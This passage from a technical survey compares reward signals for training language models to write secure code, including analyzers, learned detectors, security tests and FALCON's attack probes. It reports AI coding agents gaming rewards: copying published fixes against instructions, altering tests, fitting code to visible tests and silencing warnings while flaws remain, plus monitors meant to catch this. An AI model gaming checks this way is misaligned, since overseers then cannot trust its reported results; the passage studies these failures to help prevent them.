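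The reward also doesn't measure whether the original answer worked. If the original lookup misspells a column name, a rollout that repeats the mistake scores at least as well as one that corrects it. At best, these comparisons preserve the model's existing ability to write working code.

### The Effective Safety Rate

Wu and colleagues report the *Effective Safety Rate* (ESR), which gives partial credit for function. For N tasks,

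ESR = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + f_N s_N) / N

where sᵢ is 1 if the program for task i is secure and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is its function score from 0 to 1. On CWEval, fᵢ is the share of functional tests passed. A secure program that passes half its tests therefore adds 0.5 to the sum, although it would count as a failure under func-sec@1.

CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each program from 0 to 5, and Wu and colleagues divided the rating by 5. The table gives the average ESR over the two benchmarks, followed by the scores on CWEval alone:

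| Model | Average: original | Average: ProSec | Average: SafeCoder | Average: SecCoderX | CWEval: original | CWEval: SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0 | 11.6 | 17.2 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4 | 13.1 | 19.5 | 31.9 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5 | 20.5 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 32.9 | 34.3 |

SecCoderX raised the average for all three models, while ProSec and SafeCoder lowered it for all three. Wu and colleagues describe their improvement as about 10%, a relative figure that amounts to 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

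The gain was smaller on CWEval, which uses tests to measure function. The same model improved by 1.4 points there, and CodeLlama got slightly worse. The 7B model wrote secure programs for 46 of the 119 tasks, up from 40, but its function score fell from 60.2% to 56.1%. Only the 3B model improved more on CWEval than on CyberSecEval.

Much of the result therefore depends on Gemini's ratings. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and found the vast majority correct, but they don't give a number. They also argue that CyberSecEval and CWEval rank models similarly for function. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception, with the highest function score of five models on CyberSecEval (95.1%) and the lowest on CWEval (35.3%). Formatting problems could explain the low score, but the high score isn't independent evidence because Gemini was rating its own code.

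SecCoderX's trained detector did not grade either security benchmark, so the scores are held-out measures. The share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code that was secure rose from 61.5% to 69.4% on CyberSecEval, and the model also improved on CWEval. It therefore learned more than how to satisfy the detector, despite the detector's errors. It also kept its general coding ability, improving from 79.9% to 82.7% on HumanEval+.

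The older methods' declines fit the criticism by Dai and colleagues. After ProSec training, CodeLlama solved as many HumanEval+ problems on the first attempt as before, but its function score on CyberSecEval's security-related tasks fell from 36.3% to 13.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProSec for the 7B Qwen model. ProSec normally builds training pairs from a model's own mistakes, but Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on pairs built from CodeLlama's mistakes, though this can't explain CodeLlama's decline.

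To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Wu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without each one:

| Component removed | Change in secure share (points) | Change in function score (points) | Change in ESR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | −6.0 | +3.4 | −2.6 |
| Length | −5.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Syntax-tree similarity | +2.0 | −5.6 | +0.5 |
| Format | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

The detector and the length score both contributed to the gain. The syntax-tree term preserved functionality but reduced security, and the combined score was half a point higher without it. A difference that small between single training runs could easily be chance. Still, the results give no evidence that this term, the most elaborate part of the formula, improves the combined score.

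Model size made a larger difference than any of these choices. The untrained 14B Qwen2.5-Coder had an average ESR of 41.8%, six points above the trained 7B model.

### Scores for steps and tokens

SecCoderX gives one verdict on a whole program, even when the flaw is in a single line. Two other learned signals are designed to locate the flaw more precisely.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a *process reward model*, which scores a program step by step as the policy writes it. A step is roughly a block of code between blank lines. The training labels come mostly from comparing vulnerable functions with their repairs: blocks that the repair changed count as vulnerable, and the rest count as secure. For each step t, the model estimates the probabilities that it is secure and vulnerable, given everything before it. The score is

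r_t = P(secure) − P(vulnerable)

so it ranges from −1 to 1. A simple average would let many harmless steps hide one dangerous one. To judge a whole program, SecCodePRM therefore gives each step a weight proportional to exp(−r_t / τ), where a smaller τ puts more emphasis on the worst steps.

Suppose a program opens a database, builds a query by concatenation and returns the result, and the three steps score 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9. Their simple average is 0.33, which suggests a secure program. With τ = 1, the weighted average is −0.35.

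Yu and colleagues used these scores to choose among programs from an unchanged model. On CWEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B generated 20 candidates per task. Choosing by the model's own probabilities gave a func-sec@1 of 32.7%, compared with 42.9% for SecCodePRM. A general-purpose process reward model with no security training reached 38.7%, so more than half of the gain didn't require a security-specific signal. Le and colleagues later used SecCodePRM as a training reward in the FALCON experiments.

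SRCode goes down to individual tokens. Localized preference optimization had already concentrated training on the tokens that differ between secure and insecure programs. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their model first learns to detect and repair vulnerabilities through supervised fine-tuning. It then trains with PPO on secure-coding tasks, while a much larger teacher model, with 480 billion parameters, reads each program and lists the tokens that make it secure, such as those in a bounds check. The reward for token j in a program of L tokens is

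r_j = r_orig + a_j + g / L

where r_orig comes from an ordinary reward model, a_j is 0.2 for a listed token and 0 for any other, and g is a penalty of up to 0.2 for vulnerabilities in the program. Spreading the penalty over all the tokens makes sense because many vulnerabilities consist of something missing, such as a check that the program never makes, so there is no single token to blame.

The relative sizes of the two rewards are less sensible. Ten listed tokens add 2 to a program's total reward, while the worst vulnerability subtracts at most 0.2. A vulnerable program with many defensive-looking checks can therefore score higher than a short secure one. Whether a policy could exploit this depends on how carefully the teacher selects tokens.

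In Quan and colleagues' experiments, SRCode raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's func-sec@1 on CWEval's C and C++ tasks from 28.9% to 38.5%. The same fine-tuning and PPO without token-level rewards reached 30.8%. One task asked for a function that returns −1 when it receives an invalid array position. SRCode's version did this, but a model trained with ordinary PPO wrote code that shut down the whole program, which would let an attacker crash a service with one bad input.

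This comparison doesn't show that token-level detail caused the improvement, because removing the token-level rewards also removed the teacher, a very large model that judged whether each program was vulnerable. A fairer test would keep the teacher but turn its judgement into a single score for the whole program.

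## SecureVibe: security tests as a reward for coding agents

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (September 2026) trained a coding agent with security tests, which attack the running program, whereas REAL, PurpCode and SecCoderX judge security mainly by examining source code. The agent edits whole projects, and its reward depends on functional and security tests of the finished patch. Training made the agent produce working, secure code more often on two benchmarks outside the training data. However, much of the improvement came from imitating a larger model, before the agent received any reward from tests.

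### Where the tasks and tests come from

The training tasks come from two collections. PatchEval-Gen has 200 tasks in Go, JavaScript and Python, each built around a real vulnerability that developers fixed. For each task, the SecureVibe team took the vulnerable version of the project, removed the affected feature and wrote a request for it, as Zhao and colleagues had done for SusVibes. The functional tests come from the project itself, and the security tests come from PatchEval, an existing dataset that uses them to check repairs.

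Each of AutoBaxBench's 560 tasks is to write the server side of one of 40 web applications in one of 14 programming frameworks. Language models wrote the specifications, the functional tests and the attacks. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which describes the process, reports that the generated tests agreed closely with those experts wrote for BaxBench, and that the generated security tests were more thorough.

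The policy is Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model. It works through mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets it run commands in the project.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. To decide what to teach, Wang and colleagues examined 166 sessions in which GPT-5.6 Sol had written working code for SusVibes tasks. Sessions with any security testing were slightly less likely to end in secure code, but those that tested for the task's specific weakness were more likely to. The team therefore added 95 examples of identifying likely weaknesses and 110 of writing security tests to 1,443 ordinary coding sessions. All the examples came from MiniMax M2.7, a larger open model, and the team kept coding sessions only if the code passed both sets of tests.

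### Half the reward for insecure code that works

The second stage uses GRPO with this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No patch | −1 |
| A patch that can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| Functional tests fail | −0.5 |
| Functional tests pass, security tests fail | 0.5 |
| Both pass | 1 |

A program that fails the functional tests gets −0.5 even if it resists every attack. An empty function therefore scores below a working program with an injection flaw, whereas the two could score equally under REAL's average.

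An all-or-nothing reward would pay 1 for passing both sets of tests and 0 for anything else. Here are the advantages under both rules for four possible groups of eight rollouts, assuming every patch can be applied:

| Group | Graded: secure | Graded: insecure but working | Graded: failing | All-or-nothing: secure | All-or-nothing: all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 insecure, 5 failing | – | +1.29 | −0.77 | – | 0 |
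| 1 secure, 2 insecure, 5 failing | +1.82 | +0.96 | −0.75 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 secure, 7 insecure | +2.65 | −0.38 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 insecure | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |

In the first group, no program is both working and secure, so the all-or-nothing rule gives no training signal. The graded rule still trains the model to write working code, which it needs to do before it can earn the full reward. Groups with no full success are probably common. About 15% of rollouts on PatchEval-Gen and 30% on AutoBaxBench earned a reward of 1. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 27% of groups of eight on PatchEval-Gen and 6% on AutoBaxBench would contain no full success. The real shares are probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on easy tasks.

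The model learns the same thing from the first group as it would from unit tests alone, including that insecure working code is good. The second group also reinforces insecure programs, though less than the secure one. In general, the graded rule gives insecure working programs a positive advantage whenever there are more than half as many failing programs as secure ones. It discourages insecure code only once the policy can solve most of a task's functional problems.

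Neither rule helps with the last group, because all its rewards are equal. SecureVibe discards groups like this, along with groups where no rollout has a positive reward.

Wang and colleagues didn't train a model with an all-or-nothing reward, so their experiments don't measure how much the grading helps.

### A teacher that sees the attack

To teach the model when it rarely or never writes a secure program, the team tried *on-policy self-distillation*. The same model acts as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees security hints:

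1. The student receives the ordinary request x and works on it, producing a session y.
2. The teacher receives the request and hints h, then reads the student's session. At each token, it calculates which tokens it would consider likely to come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for one session is

L = Σₜ D( π(· | x, h, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

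where D measures the difference between two probability distributions, and the algorithm treats the teacher's distribution as fixed. Suppose the student is about to paste the symbol into the stock query. A teacher that knows about the input `' OR TRUE; --` should give more probability to a placeholder at that point. The student then learns to prefer the placeholder, even if none of its own attempts used one.

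GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints at four levels of detail, using each task's description, vulnerability data and security tests. The lowest level named only the type of weakness and barely improved security, which matches the small effect that naming it had in SusVibes. The team trained with the highest level, which gave concrete attack inputs and the expected safe behaviour.

The hint method also keeps the graded test reward, so its results show the effect of combining hints with tests, not of replacing tests with hints.

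### What the training achieved

The following table gives the percentage of tasks with working code, and with code that was both working and secure, averaged over three evaluation runs:

| Training | PatchEval-Gen: works | PatchEval-Gen: both | AutoBaxBench: works | AutoBaxBench: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.3 | 13.3 | 33.7 | 18.5 |
| Fine-tuning on secure sessions only | 62.0 | 9.3 | 48.1 | 27.9 |
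| The same, then test reward | 64.0 | 12.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| Fine-tuning on a mixture of coding sessions | 54.7 | 10.0 | 43.4 | 24.1 |
| Fine-tuning with planning and test-writing | 62.0 | 12.7 | 47.7 | 32.2 |
| The same, then test reward | 60.7 | 14.0 | 51.0 | 33.9 |
| The same, then test reward and hints | 60.0 | 15.3 | 46.8 | 32.9 |

The model trained with the test reward gained 15.4 points on AutoBaxBench, and 13.7 of those came from fine-tuning on a mixture that included planning and test-writing examples. Those examples seem to have helped, because a model fine-tuned on a mixture of about the same size without them scored 8 points lower. On PatchEval-Gen, none of the fine-tuned models beat the original model on the joint score, and training with the test reward brought the best one only slightly above it.

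Even these small gains may be overstated. Wang and colleagues call the 100 PatchEval-Gen and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks in this comparison held-out validation sets. But they also say that they set aside some tasks for fine-tuning and used the remaining 100 and 420 tasks for the second stage of training. The models trained with the test reward or hints therefore seem to have been evaluated on tasks they were trained on.

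BaxBench and SusVibes provide better evidence, since the team trained on neither. Training with the test reward raised the share of tasks for which the model wrote working code by 13.6 percentage points on SusVibes and 8.2 points on BaxBench. The model's joint score on BaxBench rose by 6.9 points. Both benchmarks still resemble the training data, because AutoBaxBench extends BaxBench to new applications and PatchEval-Gen uses the SusVibes method.

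A stricter comparison covers only tasks with types of weakness that are absent from the training data. The counts below follow from the team's percentages:

| Training | SusVibes (78 tasks): works | SusVibes: both | BaxBench (140 tasks): works | BaxBench: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16 | 6 (38% of working) | 44 | 15 (34%) |
| Fine-tuning | 24 | 10 (42%) | 47 | 19 (40%) |
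| Test reward | 26 | 12 (46%) | 55 | 25 (45%) |
| Test reward and hints | 30 | 15 (50%) | 56 | 19 (34%) |

With the test reward, the share of working programs that were secure rose on both benchmarks, whereas REAL's tests-only training never raised it. But the numbers are small, and SecureVibe reports a statistically significant security gain on SusVibes only for the hint method (p = 0.012).

The hints worked best where full rewards were rare, as we would expect from the advantages above. They didn't improve the joint score on the BaxBench tasks, and on AutoBaxBench they reduced the share of working programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that hints sometimes make the model focus on security and neglect functionality.

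Training didn't reduce general coding ability. The original model solved 60.9% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 65.0% after fine-tuning, 63.4% after training with the test reward and 64.7% with hints.

### How often security tests give the wrong verdict

REAL compared security tests with a detector but graded both with the detector, so it couldn't measure how accurate the tests were. SecureVibe's lead author, Danqing Wang, addressed this in a second project, *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *AuraForge* collected 2,450 working solutions that agents had written for 347 tasks, and compared tests written by the projects' developers with tests written by language models for the same vulnerabilities.

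| Tests | Vulnerable solutions rejected | Secure solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written by developers | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| Written by models | 98.6% | 2.8% |

The difference between the two columns is the quantity J from *Rate or Fate?*, which determines how strongly a reward favours good answers. It is 0.82 for the developers' tests and 0.96 for the models' tests, against an average of about 0.22 for SecCoderX's detector. The comparison is rough because the programs differ. The tests' figures are also probably too high, because Wang and colleagues assumed the results were correct whenever the two sets of tests agreed, which happened on 93% of solutions. Code with a vulnerability that both sets missed would therefore count as secure. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that security tests are the more reliable signal where they exist.

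Most of the developers' false rejections came from tests that required a detail of the original repair. For example, a test might require a particular escaped string, even though a web page is safe as long as the attacker's script can't run. The AuraForge pipeline avoids this by first describing the attack's effect, then writing tests that check for that effect instead of a particular defence.

False rejections also cluster by task. In 33 of the 183 tasks for which agents wrote at least one secure solution, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution. SecureVibe's reward would give all those solutions 0.5, the same as vulnerable ones. PatchEval-Gen may contain similar tasks because its security tests check repairs to real projects.

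The AuraForge team also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on successful sessions. Its joint score on SusVibes rose from 2.1% to 5.9% when the team selected the sessions with model-written tests, and to 4.8% when it used developers' tests. The model-written tests covered 679 tasks and the developers' tests only 431, so the extra data may explain the difference. The team leaves reinforcement learning with these tests to future work.

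### Attacks that the tests leave out

In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (August 2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues measured how often programs pass the tests a model can see but fail others. They split the tests for 31 small Python tasks into a visible set and a hidden set that covered different kinds of attack or behaviour. For example, if the visible tests attacked a web-address check in one way, the hidden tests might use encoded characters.

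Showing five models the visible tests before they wrote code raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden functional and security tests by 19.3 percentage points on average. Qwen3-32B improved from 22.2% to 73.3% on CWEval tasks. But the tests lowered the score in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In one, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote more working programs, but the share that resisted the hidden attacks fell from 74.5% to 56.4%.

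Liang and colleagues also gave models the results of failed tests and let them revise their programs up to twice. Across 465 programs, raw test output led to 83 successful repairs, but three programs that had been both working and secure no longer were, and 15 programs in total lost functionality. Feedback that described at most two failures per round, with security failures first, led to 80 repairs. Eight programs lost functionality with this feedback, but all those that had been both working and secure remained so.

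Programs that passed every visible test often failed a hidden one:

| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| The request and visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| The request, then raw test failures | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |

Seeing the tests increased the number of fully successful programs but made passing the visible tests a less reliable sign of security. No difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the experiment didn't train any models.

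Security tests used as a reward would have the same gap. SecureVibe never shows its policy the tests, but GRPO reinforces whatever passes them, and the hints contain attack inputs derived from them. If the tests for a file server try only `../`, a program that only removes those characters may earn full reward while an encoded version of the same attack still works. More training can't correct this, since no test fails. Le and colleagues try to widen coverage in FALCON by having a model generate attacks.

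### When functional tests accept the wrong patch

Functional tests also have gaps. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first published in June 2026, Rajan (2026) asked models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. The models saw the problem, the tests that had to pass and up to 30 lines of the correct patch, which they were not supposed to copy. Rajan then ran each patch that passed alongside the correct one on further inputs.

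With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, a patch that behaved differently from the correct one passed the tests on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%. A test suite's weakness therefore depends on the attacking model, and a suite that seems adequate now may fail against a stronger policy.

These figures may overstate how many wrong patches ordinary training would reward, because a policy doesn't see the correct patch or receive instructions to avoid it. When Rajan hid the patch from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share fell to 32.0%. Some of the differences in behaviour may also be harmless. The original shares were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the problem description covers.

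Rajan's audit of existing training data is more directly relevant. A reviewing model examined 873 passing patches from the data used to train an open coding agent and judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. One of these removed checks for encrypted connections and signature methods from a login service. A patch in another dataset made a cookie available to every subdomain of a website, although the setting was supposed to prevent that. Both patches had passed their functional tests, so they were included in the training data as good examples.

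Security tests should catch some of these errors, but a policy can fit its code to them too. On SWE-bench Pro V2, the benchmark that Mehta and Chen used, Rajan found an incorrect patch for an option that was meant to reject untrusted arguments. The patch rejected only the two arguments in the tests. Security test suites may be particularly easy to fit in this way because they are small. AuraForge's tasks with developer-written security tests averaged 49 functional tests and only three security tests each.

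### Training on leaky tests

Tests that accept wrong programs don't necessarily damage the trained model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports a direct experiment on this. Zhang fixed the main analysis before the data existed, then trained two groups of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B copies on the same 250 short Python problems, with five runs of 400 steps per group. One group received rewards from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a separate set of about 105 per problem.

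The original tests accepted many programs that failed the larger set of tests, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. About half of these programs contained real bugs, and most of the others failed because of faults in the larger set. On new problems, the models trained on the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had chosen in advance.

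The models don't seem to have learned to exploit the leaks. Wrongly accepted programs were about as common at the end of training as at the start, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no increase in wrongly accepted programs either, although for one of those models the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

This is reassuring for functional tests, at least for small models and short problems, but less so for security. A bug in one programming problem rarely helps with another, whereas a habit such as concatenating SQL queries can pass the tests in many tasks. On REAL's SafeSQL tasks, where the tests did not check for injection, that habit became dominant. A security suite that consistently misses one form of an attack could have a similar effect, though no one has repeated Zhang's experiment with security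 tests.

To predict where leaks would occur during training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The share of accepted programs that failed the larger set was a good predictor (rank correlation 0.80). Developers could easily adapt this method by using a small security suite and a broader set of attacks.

### Getting the reward without doing the work

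A coding agent can also pass its tests by finding someone else's solution. Agents trained by the Qwen team learned to download the published fix for a task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later report from the same team, describes this shortcut and others, such as altering the tests and writing code that handles only the cases the agent can see.

Security tests don't prevent agents from copying published repairs, and may even make copying more attractive. A published repair usually passes both sets of tests and earns 1, while an agent's own working code often earns only 0.5. AuraForge examined 5,174 SusVibes sessions in which agents had access to the project's history and the internet. In 16% of them, the agent obtained the original solution, although its instructions prohibited this. SecureVibe also found agents searching for the original patches in SusVibes and blocked online retrieval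 through `git` during evaluation, but it doesn't mention a similar block during training. PatchEval-Gen tasks have published repairs to find, but AutoBaxBench applications don't.

The simplest way to prevent cheating is to remove the opportunity. For AuraForge, Wang and colleagues deleted the project history and leftover copies of the solution, blocked downloads, and ran the security tests in a fresh environment that the agent couldn't alter.

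The Qwen team also has a model first review each task and remove those with unclear instructions or tests that don't match them. During training, a monitor examines the agent's whole session and reduces the reward if it finds a known shortcut. Reviewers regularly look for new shortcuts and add them to the monitor's list. On three versions of SWE-bench, the monitored model passed an average of 60.53% of tasks without a flagged shortcut and 0.56% with one. Without monitoring, the averages were 40.22% and 28.57%.

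The same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the shortcuts, so these figures aren't a held-out measure. Language models can also be poor at spotting shortcuts. The best model tested in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026) reached a detection score of only 63%, even when it could compare several sessions.

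## FALCON: six security rewards compared under training

In SecureVibe and AuraForge, security tests were more accurate than analyzers or trained detectors usually are, but every task needs them. FALCON, a method that Le and colleagues published in October 2026, has a language model invent the attacks instead. FALCON then runs the program and uses fixed rules, not the model, to judge the result.

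Le and colleagues trained two small models with FALCON and five other security rewards, then graded the results with tests that none of the rewards had used. After training with FALCON, the 7B model wrote working, secure code for 68.7% of held-out tasks, compared with 57.1% after training with REAL's static analyzer. With two of the other rewards, the 3B model's training reward kept rising while its held-out score fell.

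### From an attack to a verdict

FALCON checks a program in four steps:

1. A language model, the *attacker*, reads the task and the program and writes several *probes*. A probe is a short script that calls the program with hostile input and records what happens. It contains no expected output and no verdict.
2. Automatic *faithfulness checks* discard probes that could fake a violation.
3. The remaining probes run in a sandbox. Each run leaves a *trace*, which records the input, the return value, any errors, and actions such as database queries, along with the functions that caused them.
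4. A *verifier* decides from each trace whether the attack succeeded.

For the stock lookup, a probe might call `find_stock` with an injection string that contains a unique marker, and record the query that reaches the database. If the string appears in the query text and no bound parameter carries it, the attack has worked. A probe for a file server would first plant a marked file outside the permitted folder, then request it. If the response contains the marker, the server has read a file it should not have opened.

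The attacker has this limited role because writing a complete security test is harder. It requires finding a dangerous input and knowing what a safe program should do with it. If a model gets the expected behavior wrong, its test will reject safe programs.

The attacker can still produce misleading evidence. It might define its own vulnerable version of `find_stock` inside the probe and attack that, or open the marked file itself and print the contents. Nine rules screen for such tricks before a probe runs. Three more are applied to the trace afterwards to confirm that the program under test ran and caused the event. When coding agents used FALCON on SusVibes tasks, these rules rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, mostly after the probe had run.

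The verifier first checks for memory errors and similar crashes, which count as violations. It then runs 21 detectors that look for the visible effects of an attack and cover 33 weakness types from the CWE list. If no detector fires, further rules clear traces that contain nothing suspicious. A language model judges the rest, using only the trace and the task description.

FALCON rates a program insecure if even one attack succeeds. It rates the program secure if at least one valid probe ran and none succeeded. If there was no valid probe, the result is "no evidence".

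### Why training uses only the fixed rules

During training, FALCON leaves out the language-model judge. The security score is 0 if the crash check or a detector finds a violation, and 1 in every other case, including unresolved traces and "no evidence".

Le and colleagues chose this rule to avoid false alarms. False alarms would repeatedly lower the reward for correct code, and could push the policy towards needlessly defensive programs that do less of what the user asked.

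There is some evidence for this concern. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) showed models warnings from the analyzer Semgrep while the models were writing code. One Semgrep rule warns against servers that accept connections from any address, but the web applications in BaxBench have to accept them. The prompt told the models to follow a warning only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting anyway, typically leaving an application that nobody could reach.

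*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a related problem in the data for localized preference optimization. Repeatedly revising code for security made it overengineered, and models trained on that code became less useful.

However, the judge might not have caused many false alarms. In the accuracy tests below, adding it to the fixed rules raised the false-alarm rate only from 2.3% to 2.7%. Cost is another reason to leave it out, since each training run scores about 260,000 programs.

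### How often each checker is wrong

To measure accuracy, Le and colleagues used the tests from CWEval, which come with known verdicts. They ran the tests on code from three GPT-5 models and compared each checker's verdict with the correct one:

| Checker | What it examines | Violations caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON, crash check only | Trace | 68.3 | 2.2 | 66 |
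| FALCON, crash check and detectors | Trace | 97.4 | 2.3 | 95 |
| FALCON with GPT-5-mini as judge | Trace | 99.8 | 2.7 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | Trace | 99.8 | 23.9 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | Trace | 76.5 | 19.9 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | Trace | 71.0 | 3.5 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | Source code | 72.0 | 50.4 | 22 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | Source code | 70.1 | 51.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | Source code | 73.1 | 37.3 | 36 |
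| CodeQL | Source code | 33.6 | 18.0 | 16 |

The last column is J from *Rate or Fate?*, in percentage points. The two GPT models both did much better with a trace than with the source code. With a trace, they only had to decide whether one observed run broke a security requirement.

The comparison may exaggerate the faults of checkers that read source code. CWEval can test one program against several attacks, and the program might resist one but fail another. If Le and colleagues scored source-code checkers test by test, a correct warning about such a program would count as a false alarm on any attack the program resisted.

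An independent study found a very similar figure for CodeQL. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), trained reviewers labeled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one target weakness. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep found 54%. The tools' precision implies that CodeQL wrongly flagged about 11% of the secure programs and Semgrep about 32%. For both tools, the detection rate is therefore 22 or 23 points higher than the false-alarm rate.

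Other analyzers may do better. For PurpCode, Liu and colleagues ran CodeQL and CodeGuru on the same set of AI-written programs. CodeGuru reported 11 of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous, and CodeQL reported four. These counts don't measure accuracy, because nobody had labelled the programs.

FALCON's own figures in the table assume that the right attack is already available, because the inputs came from CWEval. In practice, the attacker has to find one. Le and colleagues tested this on programs written by GPT-5.4:

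| Attacker | One probe | 2–5 probes | 5–10 probes | 10–20 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 26.9% | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.3% | 22.7% | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.3% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 16.8% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks in which at least one probe exposed a violation. All the attackers faced the same programs, so a weak attacker leaves many flaws undiscovered, and FALCON's reward treats those programs as secure. Naming the correct weakness in advance didn't help GPT-5.4 (26.1% with 2–5 probes), while naming a wrong one reduced its success rate to 16.8%.

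### How a warning can disappear while the flaw remains

A model that optimizes against an analyzer only has to make the warning go away. Take this version of the stock lookup:

```python
def find_stock(cur, symbol):
    symbol = symbol.replace(";", "")
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = '" + symbol + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

If an analyzer treats any such replacement as sanitization, it will stop reporting the injection flaw. But the function is no safer, because it turns the input `' OR TRUE; --` into `' OR TRUE --`, which still makes the query return the whole table.

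Running an attack avoids this problem in principle, because the attacker's text still reaches the database as part of the query no matter how the code builds it. To satisfy FALCON, the policy has to change how the program responds to an attack probe.

Firouzi and Ghafari give an example of an incomplete defence that analyzers accept. GPT-4o reviewed its own code for redirecting visitors and added a pattern meant to allow only addresses at `example.com`. An address that begins with `example.com@evil.com` may still pass, and a browser treats the part before the @ as a username and goes to `evil.com`. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged the function.

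Lunghi and colleagues measured how often warnings disappear without a security gain. They used 73 Python tasks from RiskyPy, a benchmark built from tasks where analyzers had flagged a model's solution. They gave three models analyzer warnings in four ways, making 12 comparisons. In all 12, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. An independent check found a significant rise in working, secure programs in only two of the comparisons.

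Much of this gap comes from false alarms. Before the models saw any warnings, 39% to 52% of their flagged working programs were already secure, so removing those warnings couldn't improve security. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases in which one of the methods had reacted to a warning, the warning disappeared and the program still worked but remained insecure. These figures are upper bounds on how often the flagged flaw itself remained, because the remaining flaw may have been a different one.

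The independent check was a language model. Two human experts agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 85% of those 33. Part of the disagreement between the analyzers and the check may therefore reflect uncertainty about what counts as secure.

Breaking code can also remove its security warnings. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested PromSec, the prompt-rewriting method. 98.5% of its programs passed CodeQL, but 60% didn't run properly and only 13.3% passed the functional and security tests. When the researchers reversed the security advice in the comments given to PromSec, for example changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", the share passing CodeQL rose to 99.4% and the share passing the tests fell to 3.1%.

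A reward that includes unit tests discourages broken code but not working code like the lookup above, which passes both the tests and the analyzer.

### Repairing programs without training

Le and colleagues first compared security signals without changing any model's weights. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval's 119 tasks, received feedback from one of four signals, and revised its code for up to five rounds. Its func-sec@1 came from CWEval's tests, which the signals never used. The counts below follow from the results for each programming language:

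| Feedback | Change in share the signal rates secure (points) | Working and secure at first | Working and secure after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON, with its judge | +33.3 | 73 | 103 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | 73 | 81 |
| Judge model reading the source code | +16.0 | 72 | 72 |
| Attacker that also writes the expected results | +11.8 | 73 | 71 |

Security improved by 16 points according to the judge model's verdicts but did not improve on the held-out tests. The number of working, secure programs on those tests rose from 16 to 22 in Python, but fell by four in C++ and two in Go, leaving the total unchanged. Feedback from a judge can therefore help, but the judge's verdicts don't show where that feedback does harm.

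The last row of the table tests FALCON's main design choice. When the attacker also had to state the correct result of each attack, its feedback no longer improved the code. A likely cause is that some of the stated results were wrong, which would lead the model to change programs that were already correct.

Repairs based on CodeQL's warnings improved results on the held-out tests slightly more than they improved CodeQL's own verdicts. The gain was small mainly because CodeQL found few of the flaws. Five rounds of repair gave no sign that the model was learning to evade CodeQL, but training lasts much longer and gives a policy many more chances to find flawed code that an analyzer misses.

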